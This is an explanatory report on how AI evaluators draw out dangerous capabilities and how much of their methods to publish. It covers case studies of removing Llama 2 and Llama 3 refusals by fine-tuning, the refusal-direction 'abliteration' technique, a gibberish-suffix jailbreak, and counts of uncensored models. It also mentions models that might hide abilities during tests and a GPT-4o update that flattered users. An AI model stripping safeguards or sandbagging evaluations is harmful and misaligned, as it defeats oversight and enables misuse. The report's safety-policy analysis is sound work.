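# Publishing the methods used to draw out dangerous AI capabilities: what evaluators disclose and whether it helps attackers

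## What evaluators do to draw out a capability, and what a report can reveal

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning work with a dangerous pathogen. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run them as well. The results feed into decisions about which safeguards a model needs. (Many companies set out the thresholds in published safety frameworks.)

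Evaluators often have to work on a model before its test score reflects what it can do. They may train it to stop refusing harmful requests, train it further on the dangerous subject, or connect it to software tools. This work is called elicitation, and evaluators have to decide how much of it to describe when they report their results. A description detailed enough for a colleague to check the result may also let a criminal draw out the same capability.

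### Why a weak test shows little

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help an amateur build a weapon, so evaluators set proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists the usual forms: multiple-choice questions, open questions that a person marks, tasks that the model carries out as an agent (planning and acting over many steps), and trials of how much better people do at a hard task with the model's help. If the model does badly, developers typically conclude that it lacks the capability and that they can release it without special safeguards.

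That conclusion is only as reliable as the evaluators' effort to get a better score. *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability by having it perform the proxy tasks. Showing that a model lacks one is harder, because the model might not reveal what it can do. A model may fail a task because it is unable to do it, but also because it declined, ran out of time, or had no way to look something up.

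OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is an example. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released model scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A copy that OpenAI had retrained, partly to stop it refusing, scored above the approximate human expert baseline. A reader who saw only the zero would not have learned how much the model knew about the subject.

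Shah and colleagues define elicitation as the search for a score that represents the full capabilities someone could probably reach by improving the finished model, through further training, better prompts or more computation, with an effort "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They give three reasons for doing this. First, anyone who gets hold of a model can easily strip out its safeguards, so an upper bound on the risk has to come from a model without them. Second, people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. They cite Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. Third, active elicitation gives some assurance that nobody has adjusted the model to fail the test while it keeps the ability.

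Evaluators can always find another way to raise a score, so the work has no natural stopping point. They could aim to put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues think that too conservative to be a good use of time, and they leave open how much effort is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by their technical ability, their knowledge of the dangerous field and the computing power they can get.

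Outside evaluators may fall far short of all these standards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot inspect or retrain it. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits like these make evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

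### Four kinds of method, and what an outsider needs for each

Refusal removal changes a model so that it no longer declines harmful requests. It mostly doesn't teach the model anything new, because developers add refusals as a thin layer late in training, on top of abilities the model already has. Removing them requires either the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, or a company's paid service for customizing a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes studies in which researchers undid safety training with few resources, in one case with roughly a hundred training examples. Many outsiders don't need to do the removal themselves, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model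 Risk Management*.

Fine-tuning on the dangerous field takes much more work. The evaluator trains the finished model further on material such as biology problems or hacking exercises to try to improve its performance on them. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise and strong training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They add that assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Someone who knows the method may therefore still lack the means to repeat it.

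A scaffold is the program around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act in many steps, for example by running commands, reading the results and trying again. An outsider needs no training data to build one, and no weights, since a scaffold can work through an ordinary paid connection to a company's model. The main requirement used to be programming skill, but less of it is needed now. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that Claude Code, a ready-made coding agent, can write and run the necessary scripts on demand, and that chatbots can help a beginner install it.

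Prompting means choosing the words of the request, for example by asking the model to break a task into parts or to think about strategy before it acts. It requires no access to the model's weights, no data and hardly any computing, but it does take practice and enough knowledge of the field to tell a good answer from one that only sounds right.

Evaluators can add computation to any of these methods by letting the model work for longer, or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. They measure this computation in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In the AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attacked simulated networks, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The operator could get that gain just by paying for the extra tokens, without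 any particular technical sophistication.

### Open and closed weights

Whether an outsider can use the training-based methods depends largely on how the developer released the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a spectrum. At one end, nobody outside the company can access the model. Further along, users can access it through an app or from their own software, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, change them and run the modified model on their own computers.

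The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, and change the model when something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss, because people could download it. They were downloading the larger version more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take copies down, which hinders casual users, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined person can find the model somewhere else or may already have a copy.

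A published method for removing a model's refusals can stay useful to attackers for longer if the model's weights are open. The company behind a closed model can read the paper and may be able to block the method, but the developer of an open-weight model can at best protect its next model, and the method will keep working on every copy of the old one. Withholding the method also does less to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because the model stays available for as long as it takes someone else to work the method out.

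Testers also have the strongest reason to do this work on open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for these models. The developer has one chance, before release, to find out what a determined user could turn the model into. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

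### Five levels of disclosure

Evaluators have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline crossword clues, and a team of evaluators wants to know how well it could solve crosswords if somebody tried hard to make it. The team removes the refusals, trains the model on old puzzles, gives it a dictionary, and then writes a paper.

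| Level of disclosure | What the crossword team releases | What a copier still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Result and cost | "The model solved 81 clues out of 100, up from 4. The work took a weekend and cost $150." | The whole method |
| General approach | "We trained it on solved clues and let it consult a dictionary." | The clues, the settings, the program, and a good deal of trial and error |
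| Data, settings or prompts | The clues themselves, the training settings, the wording of the instructions | A working program and the skill to write it |
| Runnable code | A program that does the whole job when someone starts it | The original model and a computer |
| Finished modified model | The crossword solver, ready to download | A computer |

Papers do not always fit neatly into these levels. A team may release its code but withhold its data, or publish one prompt out of forty. How much a given level reveals also depends on the method. If the crossword team had only used a clever prompt, publishing it would reveal the whole method, and any reader could copy it in a minute. But if the team had trained the model for a month on a large cluster, a reader who knew all the settings would still need the cluster.

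The finished model differs from everything above it in the table because someone who downloads it can use it without repeating any of the work. Harm done this way is not misuse via replication, which means harm by someone who follows a published method. A team can rule out the use of its own model by not releasing it, but this does not stop people from following the method in the paper.

### Idea hazards and data hazards

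*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Two of the types it distinguishes matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which might be enough for a well-prepared developer.

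The first two levels in the table are idea hazards, and the other three are data hazards. The finished model doesn't fit either category neatly, because it is more a tool than a piece of true information, but data hazard is the closer of the two.

Bostrom thinks even the upper rows carry risk, because merely demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that someone will attempt it and succeed. A paper that gives only a result and a cost is such a demonstration, since readers learn from it that the attempt is worth making and roughly what to budget. How much that helps depends on the reader. An experienced machine-learning engineer may be able to work out the rest from one sentence about the approach, while a novice could stay stuck even with all the settings.

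Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which arises when someone draws notice to an especially potent idea, even one already in the open literature. An attacker has countless options to search through, and a paper that singles out one of them shortens the search. Any level of disclosure can carry this risk. Secrecy can too, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can do harm but expressly did not weigh them against the benefits of publishing, so his terms help classify cases without settling what should be published.

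### What readers need to know

Disclosure has considerable benefits, because a reader who does not know how hard the evaluators tried cannot interpret a low score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) show how much a single setting can affect scores. They gave models far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models they tested were still improving when the budget ran out at 50 million. On a medical benchmark, the extra tokens made almost no difference. A reader cannot tell from a score alone whether a larger budget would have raised it, and McFadyen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should state such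 choices explicitly.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned this kind of demand into a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. At a minimum, a developer has to list the elicitation methods: roughly how the evaluators prompted the model, whether it had tools or a scaffold, and whether anyone fine-tuned it. For full credit, the developer must also describe the fine-tuning dataset, how the prompts were designed (with examples if possible), the limits on computation and the sampling settings. The minimum is close to the "general approach" row of the table, but full credit runs well into the row below it, so a full-credit report would include much of a recipe for drawing out the capability. McCaslin and colleagues recognized this problem and let developers leave out sensitive details if an independent third party gets to see them.

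The conflict is sharper for some details than for others. A token budget helps readers a lot in interpreting a score, but gives an attacker little beyond the idea of using more tokens. Training data for a dangerous field is harder to decide about. Skeptical readers have good reason to ask about it, since weak data could explain a weak result, and they can't rule that out if the report says only that the evaluators did "custom fine-tuning". But specialist data is also one of the things an attacker would find hardest to assemble. Prompts that get around a model's safeguards are nearly as difficult, because they show how thorough the test was, but anyone can paste them into a chat window. Some researchers publish such details anyway, arguing that the methods are generic and others would soon find them.

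## Removing refusals from Llama 2 in 2023: result published, method withheld

In October 2023 a small research team reported that they had removed the refusals from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model, for less than $200. They published the result and the cost but withheld the exact method because they did not want to make it easy to repeat. Two other groups had published much the same finding about a week earlier, in far more detail, so the case gives some idea of what withholding a method can achieve.

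### The two experiments

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, in sizes of 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B). Each size came as a base model and a chat model. The base model continues a text, and Meta had not trained it to refuse anything. The chat model, Llama 2-Chat, answers questions and declines harmful ones. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta hired more than 350 people and collected thousands of examples of safe behavior for the first stage of safety training alone.

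The researchers wanted to know how much it would cost to undo Llama 2-Chat's safety training. BadLlama dealt with the 13B model, and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) dealt with the largest. The researchers were taking part in SERI MATS, a training program for people entering AI safety research, and their mentor was Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organization that demonstrates dangerous uses of AI.

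Both teams removed the refusals by fine-tuning the chat model. For the 70B model, Lermen and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. This needs much less memory, so a single rented graphics processor (GPU) was enough. Gade and colleagues fine-tuned the 13B model without LoRA. They estimate that, at the same rental price, the computing for Meta's original training of that model would have cost about $553,000. Undoing the safety training cost less than a two-thousandth of that.

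The researchers wrote a test of 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including hacking, harassment and weapons. Meta's 70B chat model refused 618 of them and the modified version refused 3. A person who read all the modified model's answers found one more refusal. The modified model's general abilities seemed intact. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of common sense. The 13B model scored slightly lower on most general benchmarks after modification.

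The refusal counts are approximate because the researchers mostly found refusals by searching for stock phrases. This hardly matters given the size of the gap between the two models. In a May 2024 revision of their paper, Lermen and colleagues report 744 refusals for Meta's model and 5 for theirs. A more important limitation is that a model can stop refusing and still give useless answers. Gade and colleagues had an evaluator rate how helpful the 13B model's answers were, and the average fell between "moderately" and "very" helpful. But the evaluator judged how the answers read, which doesn't show that anyone could have carried out the harmful instructions successfully.

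### What the team withheld, and why

Lermen and colleagues divided the danger of their work into misuse via replication and what they called direct misuse, in which someone obtains and uses their modified model. They took separate precautions against each.

Lermen and colleagues decided not to share the weights outside the research group, publicly or privately, to prevent direct misuse, and they took standard security measures against theft. They reasoned that the harm from a leak would depend on what else was available. Other people had already released versions of Llama 2 that would help with malicious tasks. Those models refused slightly more often than the team's own but still answered most of the harmful requests. Given these models and the precautions, the team judged the risk of direct misuse to be low.

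The researchers who removed refusals from Llama 2 withheld the training dataset and the exact method to guard against others replicating the work for misuse. They thought "the basic concept, cost, and results" would be enough to convince readers. They also conceded that the paper might inspire others to attempt the same thing.

*BadLlama* states the same policy more briefly, withholding the weights, training data and training methodology for fear of misuse. Of the five levels of disclosure, both papers released the result and its cost. The 70B paper also described the general approach, naming LoRA and giving the approximate memory required. The team offered to share its test questions on request. It was less careful with the model's output and printed several harmful answers at length as illustrations.

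This level of disclosure suited the team's largely political purpose. On October 12, 2023, the team announced the 70B result on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*. In the post, the team urged Meta to reconsider releasing the weights of powerful models. It argued that safety training won't withstand deliberate fine-tuning for the foreseeable future, that nobody can recall weights after release, and that much safety research becomes pointless if some developers don't apply it. A legislator weighing that argument needs to know that removal costs $200 but doesn't need the training settings.

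An engineer who doubted the result had neither the data nor the method, and could check it only by doing similar work from scratch. Other groups had already done such work.

### Two groups had already published

In the first week of October, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Shadow Alignment* that they had removed the refusals from eight open-weight chat models from five organizations, including the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, which took about an hour of GPU time. On 200 test questions, the original models gave forbidden answers between 0% and 25.5% of the time. After fine-tuning, every model did so at least 98% of the time.

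Yang and colleagues, by contrast, described how they built their dataset and listed their training settings. In their ethics statement, they admit a "notable risk" of misuse but argue that without openness, malicious people could exploit the weakness in secret while nobody worked on a defense. Palisade's researchers had responded to the same result by calling for Meta to stop releasing weights, but Yang and colleagues support open release and want developers to make the models harder to subvert.

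The other paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), came out in the same week. It showed that even a closed model was vulnerable if its owner sold fine-tuning as a service. The researchers paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The share of the model's answers to harmful requests that received the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, that share rose from 0.3% to 50% with the same ten examples and to 80% with a hundred.

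Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on ordinary, harmless datasets, and this too weakened their refusals. Fine-tuning on one widely used set of general instructions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. This makes the effect hard to keep secret, because a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service might discover it by accident.

Their disclosure policy fell between the other two. They told OpenAI before they published, and they released their code, which they thought added little risk because normal fine-tuning was already enough to do the damage. They withheld the openly harmful training examples and their own test questions because they thought releasing them would make it easier for others to find and use harmful behaviors. They also reported results on a public set of harmful requests so that other researchers could still check the work. They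 printed a second set of ten training examples, which contained nothing openly harmful and got past every filter they tried. Training on these examples still broke down the refusals of both models.

| Date (2023) | Group | Models | What the group released |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of October | Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models, up to 13B | Method and training settings |
| First week of October | Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2-Chat 7B | Code, settings and one small dataset, but not the openly harmful data |
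| October 12 (forum posts), end of October (papers) | Lermen and colleagues; Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B and 13B | Results and cost, the general approach for 70B, and test questions on request |

By the time the Palisade team announced its result, a close equivalent of its method was already public, so withholding the method could protect very little. The LessWrong post cites Yang and colleagues, and a reader who wanted the missing details could follow the reference. The two groups had worked in parallel without knowing about each other, and it would be unfair to say the Palisade researchers should have foreseen the overlap.

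Withholding the method could still have protected the new part of Palisade's work, which was fine-tuning the 70B model on one GPU. Yang and colleagues had stopped at 13B because of their hardware. But the key to that step was LoRA, a standard technique that the paper named. The withheld dataset was probably not much of an obstacle either. Yang and colleagues had needed 100 question-and-answer pairs, while Palisade later disclosed that its dataset had about 5,000 for the 70B work and about 18,000 lower-quality ones for BadLlama.

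### What OpenAI could do and Meta could not

Telling the developer first helped only with the closed model. Over the following weeks, OpenAI seems to have become stricter about the data customers uploaded. In November, Zhan, Fang and colleagues carried out a similar attack on GPT-4 as part of a testing effort with OpenAI (*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, 2023). They used 340 examples and put the cost at under $245. The modified model gave harmful answers to 94.9% of test requests, up from 6.8%. OpenAI added filters after they reported this, but the researchers' training examples still got through.

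In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* found that OpenAI's filter did block openly harmful data for GPT-4. Ten harmful examples still weakened GPT-3.5's safeguards, and harmless datasets passed the GPT-4 filter and raised that model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 on a five-point scale. The two studies used different data, so they don't show exactly when or how the filter improved. OpenAI could still respond to such findings, but Meta could not do so for the copies of Llama 2 already in circulation.

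Zhan and colleagues had used an unrestricted version of Llama 2 70B, which someone else had built, to help produce their training data. This made it easier to attack a stronger model.

### Unrestricted versions of Llama 2

People who wanted an unrestricted Llama 2 in October 2023 could use a public version without needing any of these papers. Gade and colleagues list versions without safeguards at 7B, 13B and 70B, along with similar versions of two other model families. Most of their makers started with Meta's base model, which had no refusals to remove, and trained it to follow instructions using data without examples of refusing.

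Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) recall in *unRLHF*, a companion post to the BadLlama paper, that the Palisade team was also surprised when Meta released the base models, having expected only the chat versions. With the base models public, keeping the removal method secret offered much less protection, since anyone with ordinary fine-tuning skills could start from a base model and avoid refusals altogether.

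The public versions were still somewhat worse. Gade and colleagues compared BadLlama with the unrestricted 13B model that led a public ranking. On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the public model refused about 13% and BadLlama about 2%. On the team's own test, the public model complied with 60 to 80% of requests, depending on the category, while BadLlama complied with 90% of hate speech requests and nearly all the others. Human raters also found BadLlama more helpful overall. By keeping BadLlama's weights private, the team denied the public a better tool than the one it had. The benefit was real but modest, because a user can ask again when a model refuses. With three attempts per request, the public model's refusals fell to about 2%.

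None of these studies looked for people who had misused a modified Llama 2 or investigated whether anyone had followed a published method. The dates and the public models show that withholding the method could prevent little by then, but they don't show how much harm there was.

### Objections on LessWrong

Some readers on LessWrong thought the team had disclosed too much. One commenter had found the same weakness in their own projects but chose not to post about it, because they thought it wrong to publicize a safety problem without offering a solution. They downvoted both of the team's posts for describing the mechanics so extensively. Another commenter had found it "frighteningly easy" to make Llama forget its training, and planned to take the results to politicians privately. A third had noticed the same thing while fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

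Three people in one forum discussion reported that they had already come across the effect, and at least one had kept quiet about it on purpose. These comments are unverified, but they support the rediscovery argument. They also suggest that more people know about a weakness than published papers indicate.

In reply, one of the authors said they had talked with many people about whether the work added danger. They had concluded that somebody had to show clearly that current safety training could not withstand LoRA. They weren't sure anyone could build safety training that could withstand it, but thought the problem had to be stated first.

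Other readers thought the danger was exaggerated. One argued that a simple, well-known prompting trick achieved the same result, and that dangerous recipes were easier to find with a search engine. Another agreed that releasing powerful models was reckless, but asked what an attacker would gain from a modified model when an innocent-sounding pretext was often enough to get help from an ordinary chatbot. The author doubted that a pretext would work for something like anthrax or a threat of mass murder, and expected future models to detect such pretexts. The commenter accepted the anthrax example but said that nobody needs a language model to write hate speech.

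Gade defended the work on narrower grounds. He had been fairly sure from the start that fine-tuning would remove the refusals to some degree, but he had not known how much it would cost. He saw the paper as a baseline for people deciding whether to release a model. On this account, the valuable part of the paper was the cost, which the team had published. He also admitted that it was "unsurprising" that people could train whatever they liked from a base model, though he found his own version, which started from the chat model, more helpful to talk to.

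One reader asked for the test questions so that safety researchers would have a better benchmark, but accepted that the method should stay private. Another wanted to study what the add-on did inside the model, and one of the authors offered them access to it. The offer went beyond the paper's policy, which ruled out sharing the weights even privately. The 2024 revision says only that the team did not release the weights publicly.

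### Llama 3 in 2024

Palisade returned to the subject in July 2024, after Meta had released Llama 3. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from the 70B version in 45 minutes on a single GPU, for less than $2.50, and from the 8B version in five minutes, for less than 50 cents. Newer techniques cut the time to 30 minutes for the 70B version and one minute for the 8B version. A free online service could also remove the 8B version's refusals in half an hour.

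The modified models rarely refused. On questions about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the 70B model's compliance rate rose from 7% to between 96% and 100%, depending on the technique. Most scores on tests of general ability barely changed, although the 8B model lost up to eight points on a test of school mathematics. Volkov cautions that the compliance rate counts attempts to answer, so even a model that produced gibberish could score well.

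The $200 and $2.50 figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 budget included making the training data, while Volkov reused the data from the earlier papers. Both figures are also upper limits. Volkov estimates that the computing time needed to remove refusals from models of similar ability fell from hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 number is rough, scaled up from another group's ordinary fine-tuning of a smaller model. Part of the decline came from retraining smaller models rather than from better removal methods, since the 8B version of Llama 3 scored about as well on MMLU as the 65B version of the first Llama.

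Palisade's disclosure also changed. The revised 70B paper of May 2024 described the training in slightly more detail. It dropped the argument that concept, cost and results were enough, and the admission that the work might inspire imitators. *Badllama 3* discloses much more. It names three techniques, one of them from another group's 2024 paper on how models represent refusal, explains the mathematics of each, and identifies the software. Palisade still kept the training data private, though Volkov promised to publish reproducible evaluations in a later version. The paper has no section on ethics or disclosure.

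Volkov doesn't explain the change, but the paper gives some hints. It describes the main technique as the industry standard, so little was left to withhold except the data. It also notes that someone had publicly released a high-quality unrestricted version of Llama 3 70B within 20 days. Anyone who completes the training can share the result as an add-on file under 100 megabytes, which others can attach to their own copies of Llama 3 to remove the refusals immediately.

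## The 2024 refusal-direction paper: method published, then turned into tools

One of the techniques Palisade used to strip Llama 3 of its refusals in July 2024 had appeared in a paper only a month earlier. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens inside a model when it refuses and does not test for dangerous capabilities. It reports that one feature of the model's internal activity controls refusal. Suppressing that feature stops most refusals.

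The researchers explained their method in full and released code for it. Hobbyists applied it to hundreds of models in 2024, and in November 2025 a programmer released a tool that automated the work. People often post their modified models on public websites, so researchers can count them, which isn't possible for most published methods. But the counts are messy, and researchers can learn little about harm from them.

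### A single direction in 13 models

The paper is a work of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. As a language model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many suspect that a model represents a concept, such as truth or humor, as a direction in that space. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

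Arditi and colleagues found a direction that corresponds to refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, which came from American and Chinese developers and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing a standard set of 100 harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests as well. One of Google's models declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, the two tests show that the direction controls refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

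The finding also helped explain a known attack, in which adding apparent gibberish to a harmful request gets the model to answer it. In the one small model the researchers examined, the gibberish worked by suppressing the same direction.

They then made the change permanent by editing a model's weights. Like the fine-tuning of Llama 2 in 2023, this removes refusals, but it needs no further training or examples of harmful answers. It also did little damage to the models' other abilities. The edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on the MMLU exam, against 79.9 for the original, and 90.8 on school mathematics, against 91.2. Scores fell by a few points on a test of truthfulness, however. The researchers suggest this is because the test asks about conspiracy theories and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

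For some models, the effect depended on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Meta's default system prompt for Llama 2 told the model to avoid harmful content. The edited 70B model gave harmful answers to 4.4% of test requests with that prompt and 62.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues speculate that their edit disabled the model's own tendency to refuse but not its ability to follow instructions, including instructions to avoid harmful content. The system prompt offers little protection, however, because people who run a model on their own computer can leave it out.

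Evaluators adopted the method because it needed few resources and showed what a model would do without refusals. Palisade's work on Llama 3 was an early case. In a later one, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism (*Guardrails Under Test*, 2026). It included two models without safeguards as a worst case, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the responses were full refusals.

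### What the researchers expected

In a short ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues said they thought their work made no new kinds of harm possible, because people already knew that fine-tuning could remove the refusals of open-weight models. Their method was simpler than fine-tuning and could modify a 70B model for less than $5 of computing. They acknowledged that this "marginally lowers the bar" for misuse, but believed it did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models.

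Arditi and colleagues also saw a benefit in publishing. They thought 2024's models posed a fairly low risk of misuse, but that this could change soon. If scientists agreed by then that refusals were easy to remove, governments and developers could take that into account. The Palisade team had pursued the same aim in 2023 but withheld its method. Arditi and colleagues released runnable code, which is the fourth of the five levels of disclosure.

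The paper's code had a scientific use that a $200 demonstration did not, because other researchers would want to build on a claim about the inner workings of 13 models and would find it hard to assess without the details. Withholding the method would also have meant withholding most of the finding, since anyone who knows that a single direction controls refusal already has the main idea for removing refusal.

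The new method's labor savings mattered more than its lower price. Few people who could afford $5 would have given up at $200, but fine-tuning a model also requires collecting suitable examples, running the training and checking that it hasn't damaged the model. The new method needed no harmful answers and no training, so it was easier to repeat on other models. The ethics statement mentions this simplicity but does not estimate how many more people would remove refusals once doing so became easy.

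### From research code to an automated tool

Hobbyists named the technique "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". During 2024 they posted modified models, tutorials and scripts. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had about 600 abliterated models that year, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public.

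Most of these people probably didn't need to understand the research, because a handful of programmers had turned the method into scripts that others could run. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 548 abliterated models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. The descriptions of 180 of them mentioned the script the maker had used, and those 180 models involved only six different scripts.

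Using the scripts still took some skill until November 2025, when the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a tool that finds suitable changes to a model and applies them automatically. The process can take as little as a few minutes, according to Michigan Public. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026).

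The most detailed study of what followed is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for words that people use to advertise models that don't refuse requests, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. They found 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted into original modified models, compressed copies, mergers of several models, harmful datasets and false alarms.

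The search found 3,471 original modified models posted from January 2024 to early March 2026, including fine-tuned models as well as abliterated ones. People posted about 89 a month in the 22 months before the tool came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The timing suggests that the tool was a major cause. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. In early 2026, the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. Its users made 4.6 models each on average, and about half posted more than one, whereas roughly 70% of people who used fine-tuning stopped after their first. One account modified 72 base models in 79 days.

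The surge came seventeen months after the paper. During that time, anyone with the right skills could have used the published code, and hundreds of people did use it or something based on it. But most of the growth came after somebody packaged the method for people without those skills. "Runnable code" can therefore mean anything from a research program that an expert can adapt to a finished product that does nearly everything for its user. Arditi and colleagues released a research program, which helped others build finished products.

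### Problems with the before-and-after comparison

The rise from 89 to 338 models a month doesn't measure the effect of the tool alone. The earlier figure is an average over 22 months, so it doesn't show any growth already under way. Models made without the tool, or with no tool that 10a Labs could identify, also seem to have become more common after November 2025.

Another likely cause is that developers released new open-weight models in the same months, which gave hobbyists more to modify. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found, before the tool existed, that the number of modified models tended to jump after developers released popular base models, and that growth slowed in 2025 when fewer notable ones appeared. A smaller surge might therefore have happened in the winter of 2025–26 even without the tool.

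GPT-5's classifications could also be wrong. 10a Labs did not check them against human judgments or measure their error rate. For 21% of the originals, the description didn't indicate the technique. The searches also missed private models, models on other websites and any whose makers didn't advertise the lack of refusals. If people became more likely to label their models in recognizable ways, for example because the tool did it for them, some of the apparent growth would come from changes in labeling rather than from more models.

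None of these problems seems large enough to explain the whole increase. The nearly fourfold increase began in the month the tool was released, and more than half of the new models were made with it. This is strong evidence that easier software led to more modified models.

### Why the counts disagree

Published totals of models with their refusals removed range from a few thousand to more than 11,000, mostly because researchers count different things. After a hobbyist removes the refusals from a model, other people might compress it in several ways so that it runs on ordinary computers. One group counts all of these as a single model, while another counts every version. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies.

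| Source | Period covered | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | All models without effective safeguards, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Models whose labels suggest that someone weakened their safeguards, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original modified models only | 3,471 |
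| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with the automated tool, by its author's own figure | More than 3,500 |

Lin and colleagues used a different method to reach the highest number. They mapped how models and training datasets on Hugging Face derived from one another, and trained a program to infer from these relationships which models lacked safeguards. They tested 84 of the models it picked out, and all were uncensored. But their definition of "uncensored" also includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral.

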